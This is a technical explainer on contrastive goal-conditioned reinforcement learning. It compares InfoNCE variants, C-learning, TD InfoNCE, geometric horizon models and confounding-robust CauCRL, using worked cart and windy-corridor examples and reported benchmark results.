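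Another option is a loss with no free offset, such as the binary loss. Poole and colleagues discuss another, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), whose only optimal score is 1 plus the log density ratio. They find that estimates from losses of this kind vary a lot from batch to batch, while InfoNCE's are steadier but more biased.

### Comparing anchors for one goal

The backward version of InfoNCE turns the line-up around. It fixes a future state and trains the network to find the anchor that led to it, so each line-up is a column of the score matrix. By Bayes' rule, p(s, a | g) / p(s, a) equals p(g | s, a) / p(g), so the density ratio in the optimal score is the same as before. The offset now depends only on the goal:

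f*(s, a, g) = log [p₊(g | s, a) / p₋(g)] + d(g)

In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) train with this loss and note that the extra term cannot affect which action scores highest. For the cart, adding 3 to all scores for position 1 gives 1.485 for sprint and 3.577 for walk, so walk still scores higher by 2.092. But scores for different goals can no longer be compared. Sprint now scores higher for position 1 than for position 2, even though it spends 90% of its discounted future at position 2. This is a problem for a program that chooses among goals, but not for an agent that has been given its goal.

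*PRTS* shows why the direction matters in practice. Its goals are written instructions for a robot, and all the time steps of a demonstration share one instruction. In the forward direction, the network learns to match each state-action pair to its instruction from the batch. This teaches it to recognise the task, but pushes the first and last steps of a demonstration towards the same score. In the backward direction, each instruction has many correct state-action pairs, and the target for each pair is proportional to γ^(T−t), where T−t is the number of steps left. The optimal score is then (T−t) · log γ plus a constant for the instruction, so it rises as the robot nears completion. At γ = 0.99, a step 100 steps from completion scores about 1 lower than the final step.

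The forward offset is harmless when comparing goals but not when comparing actions. *PRTS* treats it as harmless because a learned bias can absorb it without disturbing the information about time. The problem with comparing actions does not affect the robot, because a separate network, trained to imitate demonstrations, produces its actions.

### Adding both directions

The symmetric loss is the sum of the forward and backward losses. The forward loss allows only offsets that depend on the anchor, and the backward loss allows only offsets that depend on the goal. A score that minimises both can therefore have only a constant offset, so comparisons between actions and between goals are both valid. Park and colleagues assume this form for the score they use in planning. They add up scores for several pairs of states, so an offset that varied from pair to pair would distort the total. For a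 trained network, the constant offset is an assumption, since it requires both losses to reach their minimum at once.

| Training | What remains free | Comparing actions for one goal | Comparing goals for one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary loss | Nothing | Valid | Valid |
| Forward InfoNCE | A term for each state-action pair | Not valid | Valid |
| Forward with penalty | Roughly one constant | Approximately valid | Valid |
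| Forward with log average subtracted | Nothing, apart from sampling error | Valid | Valid |
| Backward InfoNCE | A term for each goal | Valid | Not valid |
| Symmetric InfoNCE | One constant | Valid | Valid |

### What the form of the score can express

The formulas above assume that the network can output any score. An inner product of unrestricted codes can take any value, but other common forms of the score have a limited range.

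A negative distance between codes is never above zero, while the log density ratio is positive whenever a goal is more common after the action than among the negatives. A distance can represent such ratios only if an offset moves all the scores down. InfoNCE allows this offset, and the penalty encourages it. With 256 candidates, the penalty shifts scores by about −5.5, so a negative distance can represent ratios up to 256. A loss with a fixed zero point is a poor match for a negative distance. Under the binary loss, for example, a negative distance can never give a true pair a probability above one half.

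With codes of length 1, scores stay between −1 and 1, so the exponentials of two scores can differ by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. The cart example already exceeds this limit, because walk's occupancy at position 1 is 8.1 times sprint's. The scores could still rank walk above sprint there, but they would understate the difference. The restriction also keeps the loss high. Even if the real future scores 1 and 255 negatives all score −1, the softmax gives the real future a probability of only 2.8%.

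Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 widens their range to between −10 and 10 and raises the largest factor to e²⁰, nearly 500 million. *PRTS* uses unit-length codes with a learned temperature.

An inner product is also symmetric, so when one network encodes both states, the score for going from u to v equals the score for going from v to u. These scores should sometimes differ, because a robot can fall off a ledge more easily than it can climb back. Park and colleagues break the symmetry by rotating one of the two codes with a learned matrix before taking the inner product. The rotation keeps the codes at length 1. The usual method avoids the problem by encoding state-action pairs and goals with separate networks.

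### How the losses and scores compare in practice

In the 2022 experiments, which used inner products, InfoNCE with the penalty beat the binary loss on three tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues concluded that changing the loss sometimes helps, but that both losses can work.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader comparison in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, using JaxGCRL, a fast set of simulated tasks. They trained agents with ten losses, using ten random seeds for each, on tasks in which a four-legged ant walks, pushes things or crosses mazes and a robot arm pushes an object. The score was a negative distance. Agents trained with the InfoNCE family of losses or a loss called DPO reached the goal at least once in the largest share of episodes. The binary loss was among the four least effective. Forward, backward and symmetric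 InfoNCE performed too similarly to rank.

Every loss in the comparison included the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, so the near-tie does not show that the offset is harmless. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call the penalty essential and report that InfoNCE performs significantly worse without it, but they cite the 2022 paper for this.

The ranking may also depend as much on the use of distances as on the losses themselves. The InfoNCE family and DPO depend only on differences between scores, so they can work well with a score that cannot be positive. Three of the four weakest losses have a fixed zero point. SPPO, one of these three, trains true pairs towards a score of 1, which a negated distance cannot reach. The fourth, IPO, uses differences but pushes each one towards exactly 1, however large the true ratio is. The binary loss did better with inner products in 2022, which fits this explanation,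 though the tasks and networks were also different.

DPO is equivalent to InfoNCE with two candidates, so it has the same optimal score and free offset. But agents trained with DPO spent less time at the goal than those trained with InfoNCE. The difference must therefore come from how well a real network approaches the optimum.

The researchers compared five forms of the score, using symmetric InfoNCE, the same penalty and five seeds. Inner products and ordinary distances clearly beat cosine similarity, which is the inner product of unit-length codes. They used cosine similarity without a temperature, so its scores had the narrow range described above. The penalty added to the problem, because with 256 candidates and scores between −1 and 1, the logarithm of the sum cannot fall below 4.5. The penalty therefore never vanishes and keeps pushing every score towards −1. The result is evidence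 only against unscaled cosine similarity and doesn't rule out unit-length codes in general.

With Euclidean distance, agents stayed near the goal much longer than with the other forms. Squaring the distance made performance worse, especially on this measure. The researchers point out that a squared distance violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. Squaring also makes the offset easier to produce, because moving a state-action code in a direction that no goal code uses lowers all its scores by the same amount.

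No form was best on every task. The two ordinary distances did well with the ant but poorly on the arm's pushing task, and results varied widely between seeds. In longer runs of 300 million steps with larger networks, Euclidean distance with InfoNCE did best by a wide margin on three walking tasks, while the inner product did best when the ant had to push a ball to a target. Even then, success rates on the ball task and in the largest maze stayed around 40%.

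## C-learning and TD InfoNCE: whose behaviour the score describes

The positives come from the same source with either loss, so the numerator of the density ratio is still an average over all the policies in the data and all their commanded goals. But a person who sets a goal needs to know how likely that goal is if the agent takes a given action and then keeps trying to reach it.

Eysenbach and colleagues note in a footnote that contrastive RL estimates the chance that the goal-conditioned policies, taken together, visit the goal, while C-learning, their earlier method, estimates this chance for only the policy commanded to reach that goal. The two chances can be highest for different actions.

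### Walks that stop early

In the original cart example, the choice between sprint and walk determined the cart's whole future. Suppose instead that walking involves a second decision. After one step, the cart is still at position 0, and the collector can either carry on, which brings the cart to position 1 at step 3 as before, or stay at position 0 forever. Collectors who have started to walk carry on with probability q, and γ is still 0.9.

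Counted from the second decision, carrying on gives the goal an occupancy of 0.9, because the cart spends one more step at position 0 and the rest of its future at position 1. Staying gives the goal an occupancy of 0. The recursion for discounted occupancy then gives, for the initial choice to walk,

0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · [q · 0.9 + (1−q) · 0] = 0.81q

Sprint's occupancy is still 0.1, so sprint has the higher score whenever q is below 0.1/0.81, or about 0.123. At q = 0.1, walk's occupancy is 0.081 and sprint's score is 0.21 higher. But an agent that wants to reach position 1 would always carry on, and for that agent walk's occupancy is 0.81, more than eight times sprint's. An agent that chooses the higher-scoring action would therefore choose the wrong one, even though the score correctly describes the collectors' behaviour.

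Even careful collectors can produce a low q, because many of the walkers may have had another goal. Suppose half of all commands are for position 0, and agents with this command start to walk and then stay. Agents sent to position 1 sprint nine times out of ten and otherwise walk. Then for every ten walkers sent to position 0, one is sent to position 1, so q is 1/11, or about 0.09. Sprint keeps the higher score and the agent keeps sprinting, so collecting more data in the same way does not correct the mistake.

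The filter in the policy-improvement lemma addresses this kind of mismatch by discarding data, but the main 2022 experiments ran without it. (The example assumes that the collectors and the agent see the same state. Collectors who know more than the agent distort the score in another way.)

### How C-learning changes the positives

One remedy would be to collect fresh data for every goal with the policy commanded to reach it. This would be expensive, and experience from one goal would no longer help with another. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues keep the old recordings and change how the program builds its positives. The program follows the recursion for discounted occupancy to draw each future state:

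1. With probability 1−γ, the draw is the next state s′, which is in the recording.
2. With probability γ, the draw comes from the future of s′ and the action taken there. The program ignores the recorded action and asks the current policy for the action a′ it would take at s′ if commanded to reach g.
3. The recording may not show what follows a′. The program therefore takes a random state from the negatives and counts it as a positive with weight w = exp f(s′, a′, g). This weight is the estimated density ratio at the next step, so it turns a sample of negatives into a sample of futures.

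Write C for the sigmoid of the score f. For a recorded step from (s, a) to s′ and a random goal g, the loss is

−(1−γ) · log C(s, a, s′) − log [1 − C(s, a, g)] − γw · log C(s, a, g)

The random goal appears twice, as an ordinary negative and as a positive weighted by w. The program treats w as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so training moves the current score towards the later one and not the reverse.

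Temporal difference (TD) methods learn one estimate from a later estimate, which is called bootstrapping. The 2022 method is a Monte Carlo method because it learns from observed outcomes.

Adding up the weights shows where training settles. For fixed s, a and g, the positives have a total weight of (1−γ) · p(next state is g | s, a) + γ · p(g) · (average of w), and the negatives have a weight of p(g). The best odds are the ratio of the two:

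exp f(s, a, g) = (1−γ) · p(next state is g | s, a) / p(g) + γ · average of exp f(s′, a′, g)

Multiplying both sides by p(g) gives the Bellman equation for discounted occupancy, with the next action now drawn from the policy commanded to reach g. The optimal score is therefore the log of the ratio of that policy's occupancy at g to p(g).

For the cart, suppose position 1 makes up 20% of the negatives. At the second decision, the commanded policy carries on, so the weight is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Walk's density ratio is 0.9 · 4.5 = 4.05 and sprint's is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the agent walks. If the program used the collectors' own next actions at q = 0.1, the average weight would be 0.45 and walk's ratio would be 0.405, below sprint's. Both calculations use the same recordings. These must include some walks that carried on, since otherwise the weight would be a guess, but such walks no longer need to be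 common.

The full algorithm alternates between this classifier update and a policy update that raises C for the commanded goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it converges to the optimal policy when states and actions fit in a table. New data change the negatives, and therefore the classifier's target, but they don't change the optimal policy.

### A prediction about relabelling

C-learning resembles Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, the approach behind the HER baseline. In many versions of relabelling, some of the new goals are states the agent later reached, and others are random states. Earlier work found that performance depends heavily on the ratio between the two, which researchers had to tune by trial and error.

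The C-learning loss fixes the mix. Next states have a weight of 1−γ and random goals a weight of 1+γw. Because the density ratio averages 1 over the negatives, the average weight on random goals is 1+γ. Matching the two methods' weights gives a prediction for the best share of random goals in Q-learning:

λ = (1+γ) / [(1−γ) + (1+γ)] = (1+γ)/2

At γ = 0.9, 95% of the goals should be random. At γ = 0.99, the share should be 99.5%, or 199 random goals for every next state.

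Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a continuous version of a gridworld, where they could compare predicted future states with the true distribution. When λ was too high or too low, Q-learning did worse than a uniform guess. The best λ was almost exactly the predicted value. (They once write the formula as (1−γ)/2 in their results, but this contradicts the derivation.) In a simple maze task, a good choice of λ reduced the final distance to the goal by up to half, and the formula again gave a good estimate. Two small environments are limited evidence for a general rule, but the formula was derived from the loss, not fitted to these results.

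The two methods also discount differently. Q-learning multiplies the classifier's predicted probability at the next step by γ, while C-learning multiplies the odds by γ. If the probability is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, Q-learning's target is 0.72. C-learning reduces the odds from 4 to 3.6, which gives a target of 0.78. Q-learning should therefore underestimate the density of future states. In the gridworld, its predictions did add up to less than 1, especially when λ was large, while C-learning's added up to 1. Q-learning nevertheless reached goals best at large λ, even though its predictions there did not form a proper density.

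C-learning was also more accurate than Q-learning overall. For the policy that collected the data, Q-learning's error was more than three times as large as C-learning's, and the bootstrapped and Monte Carlo versions of C-learning did about equally well. For a different policy, the bootstrapped version was more accurate than the Monte Carlo one, as expected from the theory, and its error was 14% lower than Q-learning's.

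The benefit for control is less clear. In the 2022 experiments, where agents collected their own data, C-learning beat the Monte Carlo method with the binary loss on three tasks and did worse on others. A combination of the two was consistently among the best methods. Fresh data may make up for some of the Monte Carlo method's faults, since it increasingly comes from agents that are good at reaching their goals. This doesn't always happen, as the example of the cart that keeps sprinting shows.

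### TD InfoNCE

*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) applies the same idea to the InfoNCE loss. Its score f(s, a, g, x) takes the commanded goal g and the possible future state x as separate inputs, so it can also estimate how likely a cart sent to position 1 is to end up at position 2. C-learning trains its score only for the case where the commanded goal and the future state are the same.

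The TD InfoNCE loss has a next-state part with weight 1−γ and a bootstrapped part with weight γ. In the next-state part, the network has to pick the recorded next state out of a line-up. In the bootstrapped part, all N candidates are random states and there is no single correct answer. The network has to match a set of target probabilities, which come from its own scores one step later:

target for xᵢ = exp f(s′, a′, g, xᵢ) / Σ exp f(s′, a′, g, xₖ), summed over k = 1, …, N

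Here a′ is the action that the commanded policy would take at s′. N times the target is an importance weight that estimates how much more common xᵢ is in that policy's future than among the negatives.

For the cart commanded to reach position 1, the next-state part of walk gives position 0 a weight of 0.1. The bootstrapped part divides the remaining 0.9 in the proportions that hold at the second decision, one tenth to position 0 and nine tenths to position 1. The totals are 0.19 for position 0 and 0.81 for position 1, which are walk's occupancies in the original example.

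Dividing by the sum cancels an offset that InfoNCE leaves undetermined for each state and action. If the program used exp f directly as the weight, the offset would scale every weight and carry over into the earlier scores. The policy update also cancels the offset, because it raises the softmax probability of the commanded goal among random states. An offset that favours sprint for every goal therefore has no effect on the agent.

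Zheng and colleagues prove that repeated training in a finite table converges to the correct occupancies from any starting point. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so at γ = 0.99 halving it takes 69 rounds. The proof replaces the sum over sampled candidates with an exact average, so it does not quite cover the loss they use in practice.

### How much data the methods need

To measure accuracy, Zheng and colleagues recorded an agent moving at random in a small gridworld and compared the predicted occupancies with the true ones. They used datasets of 1,000 to 10 million steps. TD InfoNCE needed far less data to match the error that other methods reached with all 10 million:

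| Method | Steps TD InfoNCE needed to match its error | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo InfoNCE | 6,500 | 1,500 times |
| C-learning | 77,000 | 130 times |
| Successor representation | 520,000 | 20 times |

The large saving over Monte Carlo InfoNCE comes from reusing data. When many trajectories pass through the same state, a bootstrapped estimate can use what followed in all of them, while a Monte Carlo estimate for an early step uses only the trajectory that contains that step. The saving does not depend on whose behaviour the score describes, because all the methods here estimated the random collector's behaviour.

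The ratios probably overstate the saving in ordinary use. Every method had the same 50,000 training updates, and the errors levelled off above zero. If a method stopped improving well before 10 million steps, the last few million steps contributed little to its score but still count towards the ratio. In a separate comparison, Zheng and colleagues traced TD InfoNCE's advantage over C-learning to the softmax loss. Normalising the weights and using more negatives made little difference.

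They also tested agents on four tasks with a simulated Fetch arm, using three random seeds. TD InfoNCE matched or beat every baseline, including Monte Carlo contrastive RL. On the two harder tasks, picking up an object and sliding one to a target, its median success rate was twice that of the strongest baseline. With camera images as input, TD InfoNCE struggled on these two tasks, but no other method made real progress on them.

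Another experiment added randomness by corrupting observations with probability 0.1. TD InfoNCE kept its high success rates, while the success rates of quasimetric RL (QRL) fell sharply. QRL learns a distance between states and assumes that an action always has the same result, so the experiment is a fair test of that assumption. It is weaker evidence about bootstrapping, because it did not include Monte Carlo contrastive RL, whose score also allows for random outcomes.

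### Joining parts of different trajectories

The collectors' average causes a more serious problem when no single recording leads from the start to the goal. Suppose the cart can now stay or move one position to the right at each step. In some recordings, it starts at position 0, moves to position 1 and stays there. In others, it starts at position 1, moves to position 2 and stays there. Together the recordings show how to get from 0 to 2, but none covers the whole trip.

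A Monte Carlo method never uses position 2 as a positive for the first move from position 0, so the optimal score is minus infinity. But an agent commanded to reach position 2 arrives at step 2 and stays there, so the correct occupancy is 0.9.

The mixture policy gives a value between these two. In each state, it chooses each action as often as the collectors did there, regardless of where the trajectory started. If one in ten of the recorded actions at position 1 is a move, the mixture policy eventually moves on, and its occupancy at position 2 is 0.47.

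| Whose future | Occupancy of position 2 after the first move | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The collectors', averaged over recordings | 0 | Monte Carlo |
| The mixture policy's | 0.47 | Bootstrapping with recorded next actions |
| The policy's that is commanded to reach position 2 | 0.9 | Bootstrapping with that policy's next actions |

The 2022 paper treats the average of the collectors' futures as equivalent to the mixture policy's future. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds for the states visited overall but not, in general, for the future after a particular state and action. The state and action give some information about which collector made the recording, and that collector continues to act in its own way, whereas the mixture policy chooses afresh at each state.

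Zheng and colleagues tested whether agents could join trajectories, often called stitching. In a gridworld, they recorded 20,000 steps along Z-shaped paths, then asked for routes between starts and goals that never appeared together in one recording. TD InfoNCE combined pieces of the Zs into C-shaped routes, while Monte Carlo contrastive RL failed to reach the goals.

In another test, 95% of the recordings followed a long path to the goal and 5% followed a short one. TD InfoNCE took the short path and the Monte Carlo method took the long one. If the paths separate at the first action, even the collectors' average should favour the short path, because it reaches the goal sooner. In that case, the Monte Carlo method may instead have failed because it had few examples of the short path.

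The offline AntMaze tasks are a larger test, and the agent cannot collect more data to fill the gaps. On the two medium-sized mazes, TD InfoNCE succeeded in 87.5% and 82.3% of attempts, against 72.6% and 71.5% for Monte Carlo contrastive RL. On the two datasets from the largest maze, where joining should matter most, TD InfoNCE succeeded in 47.3% and 56.2% of attempts, against 48.6% and 54.1%. These last two differences are within the variation between runs.

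The gain on the medium mazes may not be due to bootstrapping alone. Zheng and colleagues used networks with four hidden layers, but took the contrastive RL results from the 2022 paper, whose networks had two. In that paper, training more separate scores helped on the large mazes, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggested that capacity might matter more there than TD learning.

### What bootstrapping costs

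In a Monte Carlo method, every positive is a real state. In C-learning and TD InfoNCE, only the next states are real positives, and they carry 1−γ of the total weight, which is 1% at γ = 0.99. The other 99% depends on the network's own estimates of what happens later.

An error in a late estimate therefore affects the estimates for earlier steps. If each update can leave an error of δ in the density ratio, the total error can grow to δ/(1−γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon raises this limit and reduces the share of real states that could correct the estimates. The risk is greatest with fixed recordings, because the commanded policy may choose next actions that are not in the data.

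TD methods need extra steps to limit these errors. TD InfoNCE computes its weights from a slowly changing copy of the networks, so that the targets do not shift with every update. Zheng and colleagues also found it important to keep codes at length 1, although this had not consistently helped the Monte Carlo method. It matters here possibly because bounded scores prevent a few very large weights from dominating the targets. Zheng and colleagues list the added complexity and extra settings as a limitation of their method.

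Lawson and colleagues measured how errors grow with the horizon. They trained several generative models of future states on short recordings from a maze, then compared the models' samples with states from longer, held-out recordings. At an average delay of 100 steps, some models were about equally accurate. At longer delays, the error of the one-step bootstrapped model rose quickly. The Monte Carlo model also got worse, because it could not continue past the end of a short recording.

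### Geometric horizon models

Lawson and colleagues combine the two kinds of estimate in a geometric horizon model, a network that generates a future state at a geometrically distributed delay. Their version follows a real recording for a stretch before it bootstraps. It uses a smaller discount factor ω for the recorded stretch and the full γ for the whole future, which divides the training weight as follows:

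- The next state has a weight of 1−γ.
- A later state from the same recording has a weight of γ(1−γ)/(1−ω).
- The model's own prediction, starting from such a later state, has a weight of γ(γ−ω)/(1−ω).

In the maze experiments, γ was 0.998 and ω was 0.99, so the weights are 0.002, 0.200 and 0.798. Real states make up about 20% of the total, compared with 0.2% for one-step bootstrapping at the same γ. A future drawn this way passes through about four bootstrapped predictions on average instead of about 500, so errors have fewer chances to build up. This also introduces some bias, because each recorded stretch follows a single collector and stops when the recording ends. In the accuracy test, this combined model had the lowest error at long horizons.

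The model can also supply positives for contrastive RL. Lawson and colleagues replaced a quarter of the recorded positives with generated ones and otherwise kept the binary loss. They trained the policy only on recorded goals, so any improvement had to come from the score. The generated states approximate the mixture policy's future, which makes the numerator of the new density ratio

0.75 · (collectors' average occupancy) + 0.25 · (mixture policy's occupancy)

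A perfect generator would raise this numerator from 0 to about 0.12 for the cart that has to get from position 0 to position 2. The score would then be finite and the agent could find the route, although 0.12 is still far below the commanded policy's 0.9. The method would not help the cart whose collectors give up walking. The mixture policy gives up just as often, so walk's occupancy is still 0.81q and sprint still ranks above walk at q = 0.1. Fixing this requires next actions from the commanded policy.

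The experiments used mazes from OGBench, a public benchmark, in which each recording covers at most four maze cells but the test routes are much longer. Contrastive RL alone succeeded in 4% of attempts, averaged over four mazes. Adding positives from the combined model raised this to 36%. Positives from a purely Monte Carlo generator gave 2%, so extra synthetic data alone did not help, and those from a generator with one-step bootstrapping gave 9%. The comparison with the combined model is inexact because Lawson and colleagues gave the Monte Carlo and one-step generators a shorter horizon, 100 steps, after finding that they did worse with longer ones.

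The results behind this average varied widely. With the combined model, contrastive RL reached 70% in the medium maze and 46% in the large one, but only 1% in the giant maze. In two mazes where an ant navigates from camera images, the average rose only from 56% to 61%. Unmodified contrastive RL had already reached 82% in the smaller of these, even though the task required joining trajectories. A network can apparently join some trajectories by giving similar codes to similar states, an effect that the formula for the optimal score does not include.

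Even with better positives, contrastive RL was not the best method in the four point mazes. When Lawson and colleagues gave generated goals to a policy that imitates recorded actions, its average success rose from 31% to 79%. It reached 54% in the giant maze, where contrastive RL almost always failed.

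## The windy corridor: demonstrators who know more than the learner

Bootstrapping replaces the collectors' later actions with the agent's own, but it still takes every next state from the recordings. This causes trouble when the demonstrator could see something that the agent cannot. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) shows the problem in a grid where a short route to the goal runs beside lava. An agent trained there with standard contrastive RL fails about half the time, although the expert it learns from never fails.

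### A wind that only the expert sees

The short route takes about 13 steps, and a safe route around the outside takes about 39. At each step, the air is still with probability 0.6, and the wind blows in each of the four compass directions with probability 0.1. At six places on the short route, an agent that moves forward in a south wind lands in the lava. The expert sees the wind before acting and waits at these places until it is safe to move. The learner sees only its own position and heading.

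Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 952 follow the short route and 48 the safe one. All of them reach the goal, so none includes a fall into the lava. An agent that cannot see the wind runs a 10% risk of falling at each of the six places, so its chance of getting past them all is about 0.9^6, or 53%.

This risk reverses the ranking of the two routes. At the experiment's γ of 0.99, an agent that takes the short route, arrives at step 13 and stays has an occupancy of 0.89 at the goal. One that takes the safe route and arrives at step 39 has 0.68, so the short route ranks higher in the recordings. For an agent that cannot see the wind, the short route is worth only about 0.53 · 0.89 = 0.47, which is less than the safe route's 0.68.

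### Observed and imposed success

The wind is a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the action and its result. A version of the cart example shows how a confounder affects the score. The cart is at position 0, the goal is at position 1, and γ is 0.9. The wind is favourable half the time. If the cart moves forward in a favourable wind, it reaches the goal in one step and stays there. If it moves forward in an unfavourable wind, it falls into lava permanently. The expert moves forward only when the wind is favourable and otherwise waits. A detour reaches the goal at step 3 in any wind.

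Moving forward now has two different chances of success:

- **Observed success** is the share of recorded forward moves that reach the goal. It is 1, because the expert moves only when it is safe.
- **Imposed success** is the chance of reaching the goal if the cart moves forward whatever the wind. It is 0.5.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls this the difference between seeing, P(y | x), and doing, P(y | do(x)), which is the quantity an agent needs when it chooses its own actions.

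The contrastive score estimates how likely the goal is after each action in the demonstrations. Every positive for a forward move is position 1, so the optimal density ratio is 1/p(g), but the agent needs 0.5/p(g). The detour's ratio is 0.81/p(g). Moving forward therefore scores 0.21 higher than the detour, when it should score 0.48 lower.

More recordings from the same expert do not help, because every recorded forward move succeeds and the estimate only settles more firmly on 1. The recordings would look the same if the wind were harmless and the expert waited out of habit, and in that case the imposed success really would be 1. No method can use the recordings alone to tell these two cases apart. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) gives the general result that, with a confounder and no data from imposed actions, a learner usually cannot recover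 the true effect of an action.

The recordings may also look normal. In a random walk from *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the demonstrator seems to choose its actions uniformly at random, but the transition probabilities estimated from its data are biased.

C-learning and TD InfoNCE have the same weakness, because they also treat the recorded next state as the result of the recorded action. The problem goes away if the agent collects its own data, since its choices cannot depend on a wind it does not see, or if the agent can see whatever the expert saw. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about sequence models used for control, which can make false inferences from their own actions only if something relevant is hidden.

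### What the recordings still rule out

Huang and colleagues ask what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Their counterfactual transition T(s, a, a′, s′) is the probability that action a would have led to state s′, given that the expert chose a′. The expert's choice matters because it carries information about the wind.

When a and a′ are the same action, T is just the recorded transition probability. When they differ, the recordings put no limit on it. The compatible set contains every T that agrees with the recordings wherever a = a′. Averaging T over the expert's choices gives the imposed transition:

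P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(a′ | s) · T(s, a, a′, s′), summed over the expert's actions a′

For the cart, the expert moves forward half the time and always succeeds. Let x be the unknown chance that moving forward would have succeeded when the expert waited. The imposed success is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · x, which lies between 0.5 and 1 because x lies between 0 and 1. These limits are the Manski bounds, from Charles Manski's 1990 paper on treatment effects. Here the true value is 0.5, because the expert waited only when moving would have been fatal.

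Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the lower bound into a value-learning method for Atari games. In their version of Pong, the demonstrator sees the whole board but the learner cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better than they are. Their method weights the recorded outcome of an action by how often the demonstrator took it, and gives the remaining weight to the worst case. They report that it beat standard deep Q-learning in all twelve confounded games they tried.

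### Why the worst case is a lower bound

The worst-case occupancy of a goal is the smallest occupancy that any T in the compatible set allows. Huang and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the true imposed occupancy:

1. Each T in the set gives a Bellman equation for the occupancy, with exactly one solution. Applying the equation to two candidate solutions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of γ, so two different solutions cannot both satisfy it.
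2. The true T is in the set. If the imposed action is the one the expert chose anyway, nothing changes and the outcome is the recorded one.
3. The true occupancy solves the equation for the true T. This step requires a fresh draw of the hidden variable at every step, so that the expert's choice now reveals nothing about the wind later.
4. The minimum over a set cannot be larger than the value for one of its members, and the true T is a member.

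For the cart, the worst-case occupancy after moving forward is 0.5. An agent that compares this with the detour's 0.81 takes the detour.

### How CauCRL trains the score

A robot arm's commands are continuous, so the expert chooses any exact command with probability zero. The recordings then don't constrain the outcomes of imposed actions, which makes the worst case useless. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that T is smooth, meaning that a small change in the state, the imposed action or the expert's action can change the distribution of next states only a little. They measure this change with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If L is the limit on how fast T can change, T(s, a, a′, ·) differs from some recorded outcome by at most L times the distance between a and a′. The model's predictions can therefore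 be very pessimistic only for actions far from the expert's.

Their method, causal contrastive RL (CauCRL), works as follows:

1. One network learns how often the expert takes each action in each state.
2. A second network learns T. Where a = a′, training fits it to the recorded next states. Where the actions differ, training pushes it towards states from negative demonstrations, which come from non-expert behaviour and include failures such as the lava.
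3. The program generates imagined trajectories. At each step it draws an expert action from the first network, a next state from the second, and the agent's next action from the current policy.
4. States from these trajectories, at geometrically distributed delays, replace the recorded positives in the binary loss. The policy then improves against the new score, with a term that keeps it close to the recorded actions.

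At step 3, the program has to draw a new expert action even for the first step, because reusing the recorded one would make a and a′ equal and bring back the biased transition.

The optimal score now depends on occupancy in the imagined world. This occupancy would be a true lower bound if the imagined world were the worst compatible one, but the learned model only approximates that worst case. Without the smoothness limit, step 2 would make the unknown outcomes match the whole pool of negative states. This is the worst case only if nearly all those states are unrecoverable failures. In the corridor, the pool comes from 1,000 trajectories of a randomly acting agent, which also visits harmless cells.

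### Results on three tasks

Huang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. Besides contrastive RL and GCBC, the baselines were GCIQL, a goal-conditioned version of IQL, and HIQL, which picks intermediate states as subgoals. The table gives average success rates over the last tenth of the evaluations.

| Method | Windy corridor | PointMaze | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauCRL | 91.9% | 100% | 81.5% |
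| Contrastive RL | 51.3% | 34.7% | 62.9% |
| GCIQL | 51.3% | 34.7% | 61.6% |
| GCBC | 58.6% | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| HIQL | 51.3% | 17.6% | 40.9% |

In the corridor, CauCRL took the safe route in every evaluation episode, although its success rate ranged from 79.7% to 100% between seeds. Contrastive RL scored 51.3% with every seed, close to the 53% expected from walking the short route blind. This agreement between seeds is unsurprising because every evaluation used the same 300 episodes and the policies were deterministic, so agents that had learned the same route met the same winds.

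In PointMaze, the short route crosses three swamp cells, each active with probability 0.3 at every step, and an active cell traps the agent for the rest of the episode. An agent that can't see the swamps crosses successfully with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and three of the baselines succeeded at almost exactly that rate. Here the recordings did contain failures, including some from 600 episodes by a demonstrator that could not see the swamps. But the sighted expert's crossings outnumbered these by more than seven to one. The score averages over both kinds of crossing, which is probably why contrastive RL still never took the detour.

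The AntMaze result is harder to interpret. Rocks can fall in two zones on the direct route, and at the start of each episode the program sets whether each zone will be active. The proof assumes a fresh draw at every step, so it does not cover this task. CauCRL's worst seed (71.2%) beat contrastive RL's best (67.7%), but one GCIQL seed reached 91.3%, higher than any CauCRL seed.

CauCRL also had more data than the baselines. For AntMaze, Huang and colleagues forced the ant to cross when the expert would have waited, and kept 300 episodes in which a rock hit it. Only CauCRL's transition model was trained on these episodes. In the corridor, too, the baselines were not trained on the random agent's falls into the lava. A contrastive RL agent given the same failures would have been a useful comparison, since some of CauCRL's lead may come from the extra data rather than from how it handles the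 confounder.

### The cost of pessimism

In the corridor, the visible drawback of the safe route is that it takes three times as long. The detour is worth the extra time when the lava is real. If the expert had waited only out of habit, moving forward would have been safe, and taking the detour would have reduced the cart's occupancy from 1 to 0.81.

The bound is also too low when there is no confounder. Suppose a demonstrator tosses a coin to decide whether to move forward, without looking at the wind. Half of the recorded forward moves succeed, which is the correct imposed success. But the demonstrator moved only half the time, so the worst-case bound is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

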